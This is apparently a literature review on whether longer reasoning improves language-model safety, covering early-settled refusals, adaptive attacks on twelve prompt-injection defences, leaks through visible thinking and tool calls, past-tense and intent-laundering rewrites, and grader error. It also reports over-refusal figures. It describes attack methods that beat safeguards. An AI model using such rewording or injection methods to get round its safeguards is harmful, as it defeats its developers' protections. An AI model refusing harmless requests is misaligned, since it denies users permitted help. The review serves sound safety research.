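Ri and colleagues next tested what the thinking contributed. For each prompt they generated eight chains of thinking and cut each off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut-off chain and measured how much the answers disagreed as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree, and a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19. Eight answers chosen by coin flip would average 0.875. All four models scored below 0.2 after the first 20% of the thinking, and their scores fell further as more of the chain was included.

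From this, Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the direction set by the opening. The measure is slightly indirect because it shows that answers from the same opening agree, but does not compare the answer a model would give after 20% of its thinking with the answer it gives after all of it.

Ri and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing each model with thinking on and off. They generated 32 answers to every prompt in each condition and recorded whether most were refusals. Thinking left that majority unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. It therefore changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts, but no model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds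 of prompt, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

Some of the thinking looked like real deliberation. In 15% to 34% of the chains, the model switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The switches that did have an effect nearly always changed the share of refusals in the direction the text suggested, so these models seldom deliberate about safety but are able to.

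The differences between models were much larger than most of the differences between thinking and not thinking. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts and wrongly refused 6% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 27% and wrongly refused 45%. Further training also had large effects. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusal of harmless ones from 6% to 45%. Ri and colleagues tried nine defences on the four models. Six were based on training, and three inserted reminders or checks into the thinking. None of the nine improved both measures on any model.

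One of the nine, STAR-1, trains models on examples of reasoning from a written policy, which is close to what OpenAI recommends. It made Qwen3-8B refuse far more and GPT-OSS-20B refuse far less, but neither model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, STAR-1 uses only 1,000 examples, and OpenAI's method also includes a large round of reinforcement learning.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found that training mattered more than a prompt to think. Models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful, without a stock refusal sentence, wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts. Telling the models to reason step by step had only small and inconsistent effects.

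### Easy prompts and small models

Settling a case early is appropriate when the case is easy. Someone who asks for a bread recipe should get one, and more thinking would be wasted. Ri and colleagues acknowledge this, but easy cases do not explain their results well, because they deliberately excluded the standard benchmarks on which these models already did well. Qwen3-8B complied with 12% of the harmful prompts in one of the excluded sets and 91% in one of the harder sets they used. On the harder prompts, many early leanings were wrong, and further thinking usually failed to correct them.

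A more serious limitation is that the largest of the four models has only 20 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern of internal signals, but Ri and colleagues did not report the full set of tests for it.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from much more capable models. The paper is about how models word their refusals, but it includes a comparison of some models with reasoning on and off over 200 harmful prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 85.5% without reasoning and 85.0% with it, and GPT-5.3 refused 87.5% without and 88.5% with. These differences of one and two prompts fit the view that training has already settled the matter, although changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals, and the comparison included no harmless prompts. Newer models have since replaced both.

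*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Llama models to predict whether they would refuse a request before they answered it. The confident predictions of the better-calibrated models were almost always right. Large models therefore seem to have a good deal of information about their refusals in advance, though a model can predict a decision without having already made it.

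Studies of the Qwen3 family disagree about whether thinking makes the models safer. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers to 2,000 prompts at all three sizes tested: from 35.4% to 41.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized models safer but made the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier. Some of the disagreement is probably due to grading. Ri and colleagues put Qwen3-8B's compliance at 86% on prompts from the same benchmark that gave 41.4% in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They counted all answers that were not refusals, while *When Models Outthink Their Safety* counted answers that a classifier judged harmful, and a model can comply with a request without writing anything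 dangerous.

If thinking raises the rate of harmful answers by ten percentage points, training had not fully settled the outcome. Two other studies suggest that a model can recognise harm early and still fail to act on it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal signal and found that it dropped sharply at the end of the thinking in poorly aligned reasoning models, but little or not at all in well-aligned ones.

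*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined a medical model's responses to unsafe clinical requests. In 11 of the 14 cases where the model refused, its internal states showed concern while it was still reading the request. A clear intention to refuse usually appeared only once it began writing its response. In six other cases, its internal states showed the same concerns, but the model complied. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that noticing a danger and deciding to refuse can be separate steps, and that the decision can come late.

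### Where thinking does change the answer

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer thinking protects models on arithmetic and against planted instructions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of much larger models, suggests how both can be true. It used probes on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. On general knowledge questions that mostly required recall, a probe could often identify the model's final answer near the start of the thinking, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began close to chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned.

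In one of their examples, the model's answer really did change during its thinking. Asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer that was correct for Python 2. Partway through its thinking, it identified the difference between the two versions, and its internal state and its text changed to the right answer at about the same time.

In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model's answers to the recall questions were predictable earliest, probably because it could recall more of them without thinking first. If the same holds for safety decisions, larger models may settle more of them before they start thinking, and using a larger model would not remove the problem that Ri and colleagues found.

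The important difference may be whether the model has something to work out. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the model had to solve a problem and check its answer against a rule written in the prompt. In the tests by Ri and colleagues, the prompt contained no written policy, so the model had to rely on what training had taught it about which requests to refuse. That is more like recalling a fact than solving a problem. This difference would also explain why thinking helped in OpenAI's example of a request written in cipher.

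Training can also change how much a decision depends on the thinking. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model trained to reason about whether to intervene or hold back. Before the thinking began, a probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 of a text-only baseline. With thinking turned off, the same model's decision was almost perfectly predictable at that point, with an AUROC of 0.997. The thinking therefore seems to have produced the decision in this model. This shows that reasoning models do not have to settle everything before they think, although this model's decisions were not about harmful requests.

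Developers could respond in two ways. One is to train the early state directly, as *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes. A classifier estimates how likely a safe model would be to refuse each request, and the reasoning model learns to encode that estimate before it starts thinking. The other, which Ri and colleagues would prefer, is to reward deliberation during training when it improves the decision. The methods they tested mostly taught models to write more cautiously or refuse more often, and the researchers leave open how to design a better reward.

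## The view that an attacker who adapts keeps the advantage

If training settles many of a model's decisions before it starts thinking, some of those decisions will be wrong, and an attacker can look for them. Security researchers argue that the attacker has the advantage because the developer has to release the system first, and the attacker can then study it and keep trying until an input is handled badly. Some researchers add that longer thinking can itself give attackers more to exploit.

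### The order of moves

The developer's problem can be written as a minimum over defences of a maximum over attacks:

min over d of max over a of H(d, a)

Here d is a defence the developer could choose, a is an attack within the attacker's means, and H is the chance that the attack succeeds against that defence. The inner part of the formula gives, for each defence, the success chance of the attack that works best against it. The outer part selects the defence for which that chance is lowest. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a formula of this type for image classifiers and traced it back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Adversarial training is one attempt to find such a defence.

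Lowering the average success rate of attacks may not lower the success rate of the best one. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a harmful request, and a chatbot answers 50 of them. Longer thinking cuts that to 5. The average success rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, but an attacker who finds one of the five still gets the answer. An attacker who tries phrasings at random, without repeating any, now needs about 167 tries on average to find one that works, up from about 20. Whether that is enough protection depends on how difficult or expensive each try is.

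A reasoning model still moves first, even though it thinks after it has seen the attack, because the developer has fixed in advance how it thinks, what policy it learned and how much effort it uses. An attacker can probe all of that as a single system, so the thinking is part of the defence d. Thinking after seeing the attack does give the model a real advantage over a defence that treats every input alike.

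Randomness is a better reason to doubt that the second mover always gains. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classes of points on a line. Half the points are in class A, at 0, and the rest are in class B, split evenly between −1 and 1. A classifier that labels everything below −1/2 as B and the rest as A gets only the points at 1 wrong, so its error rate is 25%. If an attacker can move every point by up to 1, the error rate rises to 100%. A classifier that labels everything above 1/2 as B and the rest as A has the same error rates. Choosing between the two classifiers by coin flip lowers the error rate under attack to 75%, because the attacker has to move the class A points without knowing which classifier will be used.

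Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides can randomise, the order of moves no longer matters, but an error rate of 75% is still very high. The proof also covers only a single attack on each point. In the example, a class A point fools the randomised classifier half the time, so an attacker who could try it five times, with a new coin flip each time, would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Language models' answers usually have some randomness already, and attackers can exploit it by asking again.

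Deception might also help the defender. In the basic game in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the attacker has an advantage because it can choose the combination of techniques that the defender handles worst. If the defender misleads the attacker into choosing a different combination, and concentrates its defences on that one, the advantage disappears as the defender's capacity grows. This assumes that the attacker believes the deception, which it may not if it tests several combinations.

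### Earlier defences that used more computation

Researchers tried defending image classifiers with extra computation at inference time years before reasoning models existed. Some defences cleaned up each picture before classifying it, and others adjusted the classifier to suit the picture. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defences with attacks tailored to each one. The defences took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the classifiers they protected.

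Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that use extra computation at inference time, and none was significantly better than a good classifier without it. The developers of the slowest defence had reported 51.0% accuracy under attack, but Croce and colleagues measured 3.7%. Five of the nine defences were applied to classifiers that already resisted attacks fairly well. Four of those classifiers became less accurate under attack with the defence than without it, and the fifth stayed the same. The largest gain was from 0% to 33.7%, which still left that classifier well behind ordinary adversarially trained ones.

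The original evaluations had sometimes failed because of ordinary mistakes. In one case, the researchers tested a defended classifier on pictures altered to fool the undefended one. But their attack software returned a picture unchanged whenever it failed to fool the undefended classifier, so most of the test pictures were normal ones. With properly altered pictures, the defended classifier's accuracy fell from the reported 57.8% to 52.2%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 53.9%.

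This history is more a warning about testing than a prediction about reasoning models. Longer thinking seems to help language models by letting them read a rule and notice that an input conflicts with it. The image defences couldn't do this, because they used their computation for numerical adjustments.

Image research also had one clear success. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers against attacks that they recomputed throughout training. Their best classifier of handwritten digits was still right more than 89% of the time under the strongest attacks they tried, although their classifier for small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time. They could precisely limit how much the attacker changed each pixel, but nobody can set such a precise limit on how an attacker rephrases a request.

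### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the leading study of adaptive attacks on language model defences, argues that developers usually test defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against generic attack programs that use little computation. The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

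| Kind of defence | Defences | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text or markers in the prompt keep the model to its task or discourage harmful answers | 95% or more |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The model gets further training on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% against PIGuard, 90% or more against the others |
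| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden check reveals whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | Every case against Data Sentinel, 95% against MELON |

The tests differed from one defence to another, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Comparing adaptive attacks with static ones is more informative. Static attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on a benchmark of prompt injections, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Knowing how the defence worked also raised the attack's success rate against MELON, from 76% for an attacker who knew nothing about it to 95%.

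Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways. The first used a model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text, the second trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress, and the third had a language model repeatedly revise its most promising attempts. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the third method both attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a model and a defence. In every one of these scenarios, at least one contestant succeeded, while the third method succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each.

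That comparison favors the humans, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. Contestants could also watch the model's reasoning and tool calls, which outsiders attacking a commercial product often cannot do.

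Most submissions failed. In the contest's MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models. But an attacker needs just one success, and can reuse it for as long as it keeps working, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that the defence was good.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. With no added defence, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro every time and against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time. A static attack had never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so even for this more resistant model the static score badly understated the risk from an adaptive attacker.

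Willison, writing as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, concluded that static examples are almost useless for evaluating defences, and said he did not expect reliable defences any time soon. Other researchers have since changed how they test. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every attacker knows the defence it faces, except in one case where the researchers reported that they lacked the resources for this.

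### What the twelve defences leave open

None of the 12 defences relied on longer thinking. Some of the models were reasoning models, and several had a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens in the contest, but Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure what the thinking contributed. Their results are good evidence that low scores on static attacks mean little, but only indirect evidence about longer thinking. To test it directly, researchers have to vary reasoning effort against an adaptive attacker.

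Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computation. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and did not try to measure how hard it was to break. This is normal in computer security, where a defence that fails after a day on rented hardware counts as broken. But a company that wants to stop casual misuse may care a great deal whether an attack takes 10 tries or 10,000.

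Training can protect a model better than the table suggests when the attacker also learns during training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. This reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack from 45.0% to 7.2%, and that of an attack with access to the model's internals from 61.6% to 25.3%. Nobody had redesigned these established attacks for this defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

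A different response is to limit what a successful attack can do. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because injections against them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a message before it knows what to do. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a design that combines a hard boundary around actions with a softer defence of the model's text. The text defence stopped 94% of static attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. None of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action got through the boundary, which the designers had also checked exhaustively.

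Willison prefers this approach. He recommends Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three abilities: reading untrustworthy input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. He had made a related point about OpenAI's January 2025 results, which he thought were impressive but left the basic problem of prompt injection in place, because models still receive instructions and data in one stream of text. The order-of-moves argument is strongest against defences that depend on the model's judgement, and much weaker when nothing the attacker can do leads to the harm.

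### Attackers who learn from sessions the model cannot see

An attacker who gets many attempts might succeed through persistence alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of persistence from that of adaptation. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or assessing a paper fairly. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could read the defender's earlier responses. The defender started each attempt in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones.

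On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the success rate was still rising at the last attempt. Adaptation made the difference in a separate test on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their own history won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history won none.

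Memory also helped the defenders. Attacks succeeded in 57% of contests against defenders that started afresh and 31% against defenders that kept the conversation. This suggests a limit on what longer thinking can do by itself. A model can reason about one message at any length without detecting that the same person has just sent fourteen variations of it in other sessions. The company running the model may be able to detect this, but the attacker can open new accounts.

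Averages also hid large weaknesses. Attackers' overall success rate against Claude was 7.9%, but that included a password scenario in which they succeeded in half of 60 further contests. In contests over a forged authorisation to change a paper's assessment, they succeeded in none of 60 against Claude but in 26 against Gemini. An attacker who can choose where to attack will choose the weak spot, so the average understates the danger. In a later test, adding a paragraph to the prompt about which text to trust stopped all the forged authorisations but made no difference in the password scenario. The samples were small, and the models took no real actions.

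### When attackers can see the thinking

The arguments so far apply to almost any defence, but Wu and colleagues object specifically to longer thinking because it may contain what the attacker wants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally hide the thinking, but anyone who runs an open model can read it, and some commercial services have shown it to users.

Wu and colleagues judged the final answers and also searched the thinking for leaked secrets, unsafe content or responses to planted instructions. By this second measure, robustness fell as the thinking got longer. On the prompt injection test, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness in keeping secrets fell by roughly 60%, and the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

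Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. Suppose each token of thinking has a chance of at least p of revealing something the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The chance that the first token is safe is at most 1 − p. The chance that the first two are both safe is at most (1 − p)^2, and the chance that all L tokens are safe is at most (1 − p)^L. The chance of at least one unsafe token is therefore at least

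1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumption that every token carries at least some fixed risk p is doubtful. A model is more likely to repeat a secret while it is going through its instructions than while it is polishing its reply. At a constant risk per token, a model that failed 10% of the time in the first 100 tokens would fail almost every time by 16,000. The smaller decline on harmful requests fits a constant risk only if hardly any chains had failed in the first 100 tokens. The risk seems more likely to vary a lot between prompts and stages of the thinking. A p low enough to hold for every token could make the bound useless. If p is one in a billion, the bound guarantees only that the risk is at least 0.0016% after 16,000 tokens.

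A weaker claim holds without that assumption. Extending a reasoning chain can never make it safer to publish, because a secret that appears at token 500 is still there at token 1,000. This claim compares a chain with a shorter version of itself, which suits experiments that use budget forcing. But a model trained to think for longer might approach the request differently from the start and reveal less.

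How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal, as Wu and colleagues point out. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the model's answer or actions. If a model answered the planted question about books in its thinking but ignored it in its final answer, it would fail the test on visible thinking even though the attack had failed. So the largest fall, from 90% to below 20%, comes from the test where it matters least. But an attacker who wants a secret can use it just as well if it appears in the thinking as in the answer. On harmful requests, the thinking could include usable instructions even if the answer is a refusal.

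Thinking may be more revealing partly because developers supervise it less. *HarmThoughts* (2026) says that models' reasoning is under weaker safety constraints than their answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research that found thinking to be safe less often than final answers, and other research in which forcing a model to think more briefly made its answers less harmful.

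In one privacy test, whether reasoning reduced leaks depended on who could read the thinking. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined whether agents would piece together sensitive conclusions from scattered personal information. With reasoning off, four models leaked such a conclusion in 89.4% of cases. With reasoning on, the rate in their final answers fell to 81.4%, but in another 11.0% of cases the leak appeared only in the thinking. For someone who could read both, the total was 92.4%, slightly worse than with reasoning off.

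Hiding the thinking prevents most of this exposure. Wu and colleagues cite a contest in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden thinking. Participants succeeded at least 10 times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That is a low rate, but one success may be enough to expose a password if the thinking contains one.

### Tool calls made during thinking

Hiding a model's thinking does not help if the model can act before it finishes thinking. Some reasoning models can search the web, run code or call other software while they think. If a planted instruction causes a model to send the attacker a file partway through its thinking, the attacker keeps the file even if the model later detects the attack and writes a faultless answer.

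Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 examples in which text returned by one tool was designed to trigger an unauthorised call to another. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack with 100 tokens of thinking but only about 87% of them with 8,000. The prompt included a warning that tool results might contain malicious instructions and a rule against following irrelevant ones. A rule like that was the main reason longer thinking helped in the earlier injection tests, but here the model did worse with more thinking despite having one.

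These figures fit a constant risk of about 1 in 57,000 per token, which would give 99.8% robustness at 100 tokens and 87% at 8,000, but two measurements are too few to test this well. The perfect score at 100 tokens may also mean only that the model had little room to call any tools. Phi-4-reasoning could not use tools by itself, so the researchers told it to write calls in a special format and counted the unsafe ones. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests on commercial models that actually use tools.

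Developers can reduce this risk without shortening the model's thinking if they treat each tool call as an output and check it before it runs, or require a person's approval for calls that send data or money. The number of unchecked actions then matters more than the number of tokens, and longer thinking gives an attacker no extra chances of this kind if the model can't act.

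## Why longer thinking did not help on ambiguous misuse requests

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer thinking makes attacks fail, with an important exception for requests for information about misuse, such as writing phishing emails. Attackers who made these requests got answers that counted as successful attacks however long the model thought. The researchers attribute this to how the answers were graded, not to the model. If so, the exception is little evidence about the effect of longer thinking, but if the grading was sound, longer thinking fails on some of the requests that safety policies most need to stop.

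### An attacker that rewrites the request

The misuse requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that also supplies jailbreak techniques and an automated grader. The adaptive attacker from the mathematics tests received one request at a time and again had up to 25 tries to draw out relevant information, using any message it chose. It succeeded within a few tries at every level of thinking, and Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more thinking helped.

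The grading method explains much of this result. The grader compared the model's answer with the original misuse request, which the model never saw, instead of with the message the attacker sent. In one example, the attacker replaced a request that had an obviously dangerous purpose with a general question about online privacy tools. An informative answer to that question would still be relevant to the original request, even though OpenAI's policy allows the model to give it.

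Zaremba and colleagues call this a mismatch between the grader's standard and the model's policy. Many of the requests sought dual-use information, and the attacker typically tried removing the harmful purpose early on. A model that applied its policy perfectly would also have answered the reworded requests, so more thinking could not have lowered the measured success rate. Elsewhere, they write that an attack on this task should produce an answer that violates the policy in the context of the attacker's message. By that definition, some of the recorded successes would not count.

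The attacker's freedom to rewrite requests does not fully explain the result. The researchers used the same attacker in a test of rules from OpenAI's Model Spec that they considered unambiguous, and they report that longer thinking helped on unambiguous tasks.

### Requests in the past tense

A second test used the static many-shot attack, which succeeded less than 5% of the time on misuse requests in their original wording. When Zaremba and colleagues rephrased the same requests as questions about the past, the attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, and more thinking did not seem to help.

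Zaremba and colleagues then read some of the responses and concluded that the task was ambiguous. One original request asked how to plagiarise academic work without being caught, and the model refused. When the request was reworded to ask how people had done this in earlier years, the model described copying and rewording without credit, presented this as useful for detecting plagiarism, and closed by defending academic integrity. The grader marked the answer as a failure. The researchers defend the answer on the grounds that nothing in it is illegal, but this is a weak defence because a policy can forbid help with legal misconduct. A better defence is that a university's own guide to plagiarism might say much the same.

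Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) ran the past-tense test in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had a language model reword each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any version got an unsafe reply. Direct requests succeeded against o1-preview 2% of the time with either judge model. Rewording raised the success rate to 78% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only to 50% with Llama-3 70B.

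Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not vary the length of thinking, but they examined how the o1 models reached their answers. They agree that many of the answers were dual-use and often too generic to help an attacker much. But they noticed that, in the summary of its thinking, the model would acknowledge that a request might be harmful. It often answered anyway because the question was about history, and sometimes gave more detail than it should have. In those cases the model had recognised the problem and then made the wrong decision, which grader error does not easily explain.

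Developers can train a model to refuse more past-tense requests, but this also makes it refuse more harmless ones. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With a smaller share of refusals in the training data, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and over-refusal was 6%. The choice between these outcomes depends on how much the developer values historical information against the risk of misuse. The OpenAI speaker in *Paradigms and Robustness* uses historical questions as an example of a case where more reasoning alone will not determine which requests to refuse.

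### Why a fixed set of jailbreaks gave the opposite result

Zaremba and colleagues also tested 35 known jailbreaks, using the same grader and 60 requests from the same benchmark. In that test, however, robustness did rise almost steadily as the model thought longer.

One difference is that the researchers had kept only requests that broke OpenAI's internal policies, so refusing was correct under both the policy and the grader from the start. The other main difference is that the jailbreaks were fixed. A typical fixed jailbreak disguises a harmful request but still asks for the harmful thing, so the model should still refuse. The adaptive attacker could change what it was asking for. Filtering the requests alone would not have made that experiment unambiguous, because the attacker could rewrite a clear violation as a general question that no longer broke the policy.

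The scoring also differed. The adaptive attacker needed only one success in 25 tries, so a single grading mistake could count as a successful attack. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of acceptable answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 25 acceptable answers is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. An attacker could therefore appear to succeed most of the time against a model that never broke its policy. Grading mistakes also affected the fixed test, which averaged the worst 10% of answers to each request, but they would not easily produce a steady improvement with longer thinking.

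Filtering and fixed attacks could plausibly account for the whole difference, but the two experiments do not show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers could run the adaptive attacker on the 60 filtered requests and give the grader the attacker's actual message.

### A flat result without an adaptive attacker

Wu and colleagues saw little benefit from longer thinking on the static harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 or 16,000 tokens for thinking, and the other models' results changed only slightly. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as compliance or refusal.

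Wu and colleagues suggest ambiguity as "one plausible interpretation". Their caution is appropriate, because SORRY-Bench includes personal insults and military applications, where people may well disagree about what a model should do, but also malware. If ambiguity is the cause, longer thinking should raise refusal rates in the clearest categories and leave them unchanged in the disputed ones. If the model's answer is usually fixed before it starts thinking, as the experiments by Ri and colleagues suggest, longer thinking should not change refusal rates in either group.

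Thinking can also change decisions on contested requests without clearly improving them. *PowerBench* (2026) tested eight recent models on 576 requests that involved shifts of power, along with a set of control requests. The odds of a refusal fell to 0.31 times the no-reasoning level at the first reasoning setting and 0.21 times at the second. A model that refused half of the requests without reasoning would therefore refuse about 24% at the first setting and 17% at the second. Whether this counts as progress or a safety failure depends on whether one thinks the models had been too cautious or the requests were dangerous.

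### Three readings of the failures

A failure on a misuse request can mean that the policy was unclear, the grader was wrong, or the attacker fooled the model. These explanations lead to different predictions, and each may be correct for some of the failures.

| Reading | What people who know the policy would say about the answers marked as failures | What longer thinking should do |
|---|---|---|
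| The policy was unclear | They would disagree, even after seeing the whole exchange | Change some decisions without making them reliably better |
| The grader was wrong | They would mostly agree that the policy allowed the answers | Leave the measured success rate high, because correct answers still count as failures |
| The model was fooled | They would mostly agree that the answers broke the policy | Help if the model can work out what it missed |

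The third prediction has some support from a case where the harm was hard to see but not ambiguous. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into pieces that a model had to put together. When the requests were explicit and had no extra text around them, all 15 models responded safely every time. When the models had to put the pieces together, that rate fell to between 52% and 60% on average, depending on how the pieces were related. With more reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b's rate rose from 72% to 91% at the next level and 92% at the highest.

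Therefore, if a type of failure becomes rarer when the model thinks longer, it was probably the model's mistake. A failure that persists is harder to attribute, because the cause could be an unclear policy, a bad grader, or a mistake the model keeps making however long it thinks.

Golchin and Wetter (2026) reject the charitable reading of rewritten requests. In *Intent Laundering*, they removed overtly alarming language from StrongREJECT requests while trying to preserve the harmful intent. This raised the measured success rate from 3.54% to 88.06%, and they count these successes as real safety failures. Zaremba and colleagues would probably say that the policy allowed some of the same answers. The two groups disagree about whether a model should be responsible for an intention that the message no longer reveals.

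### How often automated graders are wrong

The best support for grader error as an explanation comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). Human reviewers checked 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT grader had marked as harmful and judged only 1,437 (about 22%) to be harmful. Their standard was fairly strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

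Repeated attempts made the problem worse because each one gave the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. One attack sampled up to 10,000 responses per request. On one small model, it appeared the most successful attack, but it became the least successful once Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the grader's mistakes. The 22% figure should not be applied to OpenAI's experiment, which used stronger models and at most 25 tries. The reviewers saw only responses that the grader had flagged, so the study could not measure how much harm the grader had missed.

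Other graders make many errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four small open graders with human majority votes on 596 responses. One, a classifier trained for the task, caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were harmless. The other three, all general-purpose models, raised fewer false alarms in total but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. When Gao added a sentence of refusal before harmful text that these three had caught, the verdict changed to harmless in 39% to 88% of cases.

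Could errors like these hide a real benefit from thinking in the SORRY-Bench results? Let h be the share of answers that are really harmful, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate of harmful answers is then

hs + (1 − h)f = f + h(s − f)

The measured change is therefore the real change in h multiplied by s − f. For the trained classifier in Gao's study, s is 97% and f works out to about 16%, so a real fall of 20 percentage points in h would be measured as about 16 points. For one of the general-purpose models, s is 17% and f is about 1%, so the same fall would be measured as about 3 points.

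A grader that poor could hide most of an improvement, but it could not have produced the Qwen3-8B results. It would mark at most about 17% of answers as harmful, whereas GPT-4o-mini marked about 30% as compliance. To hide a large improvement while flagging 30% of answers, a grader would have to flag acceptable and unacceptable answers at similar rates. That seems unlikely for GPT-4o-mini, which had the simpler job of telling compliance from refusal. Random grading errors therefore probably do not explain the flat SORRY-Bench result, though some of the benchmark's categories may still forbid things that the model's developer allows.

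The absolute figures are less reliable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent graders gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on the same Qwen3-8B responses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Dual-use answers are probably closer to regulated advice, because their harm depends on detail and context.

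Good graders do exist. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) checked its grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on responses chosen to be difficult. The researchers agreed with 91% of the grader's 80 judgements about harm and 79% of its 104 judgements about over-refusal.

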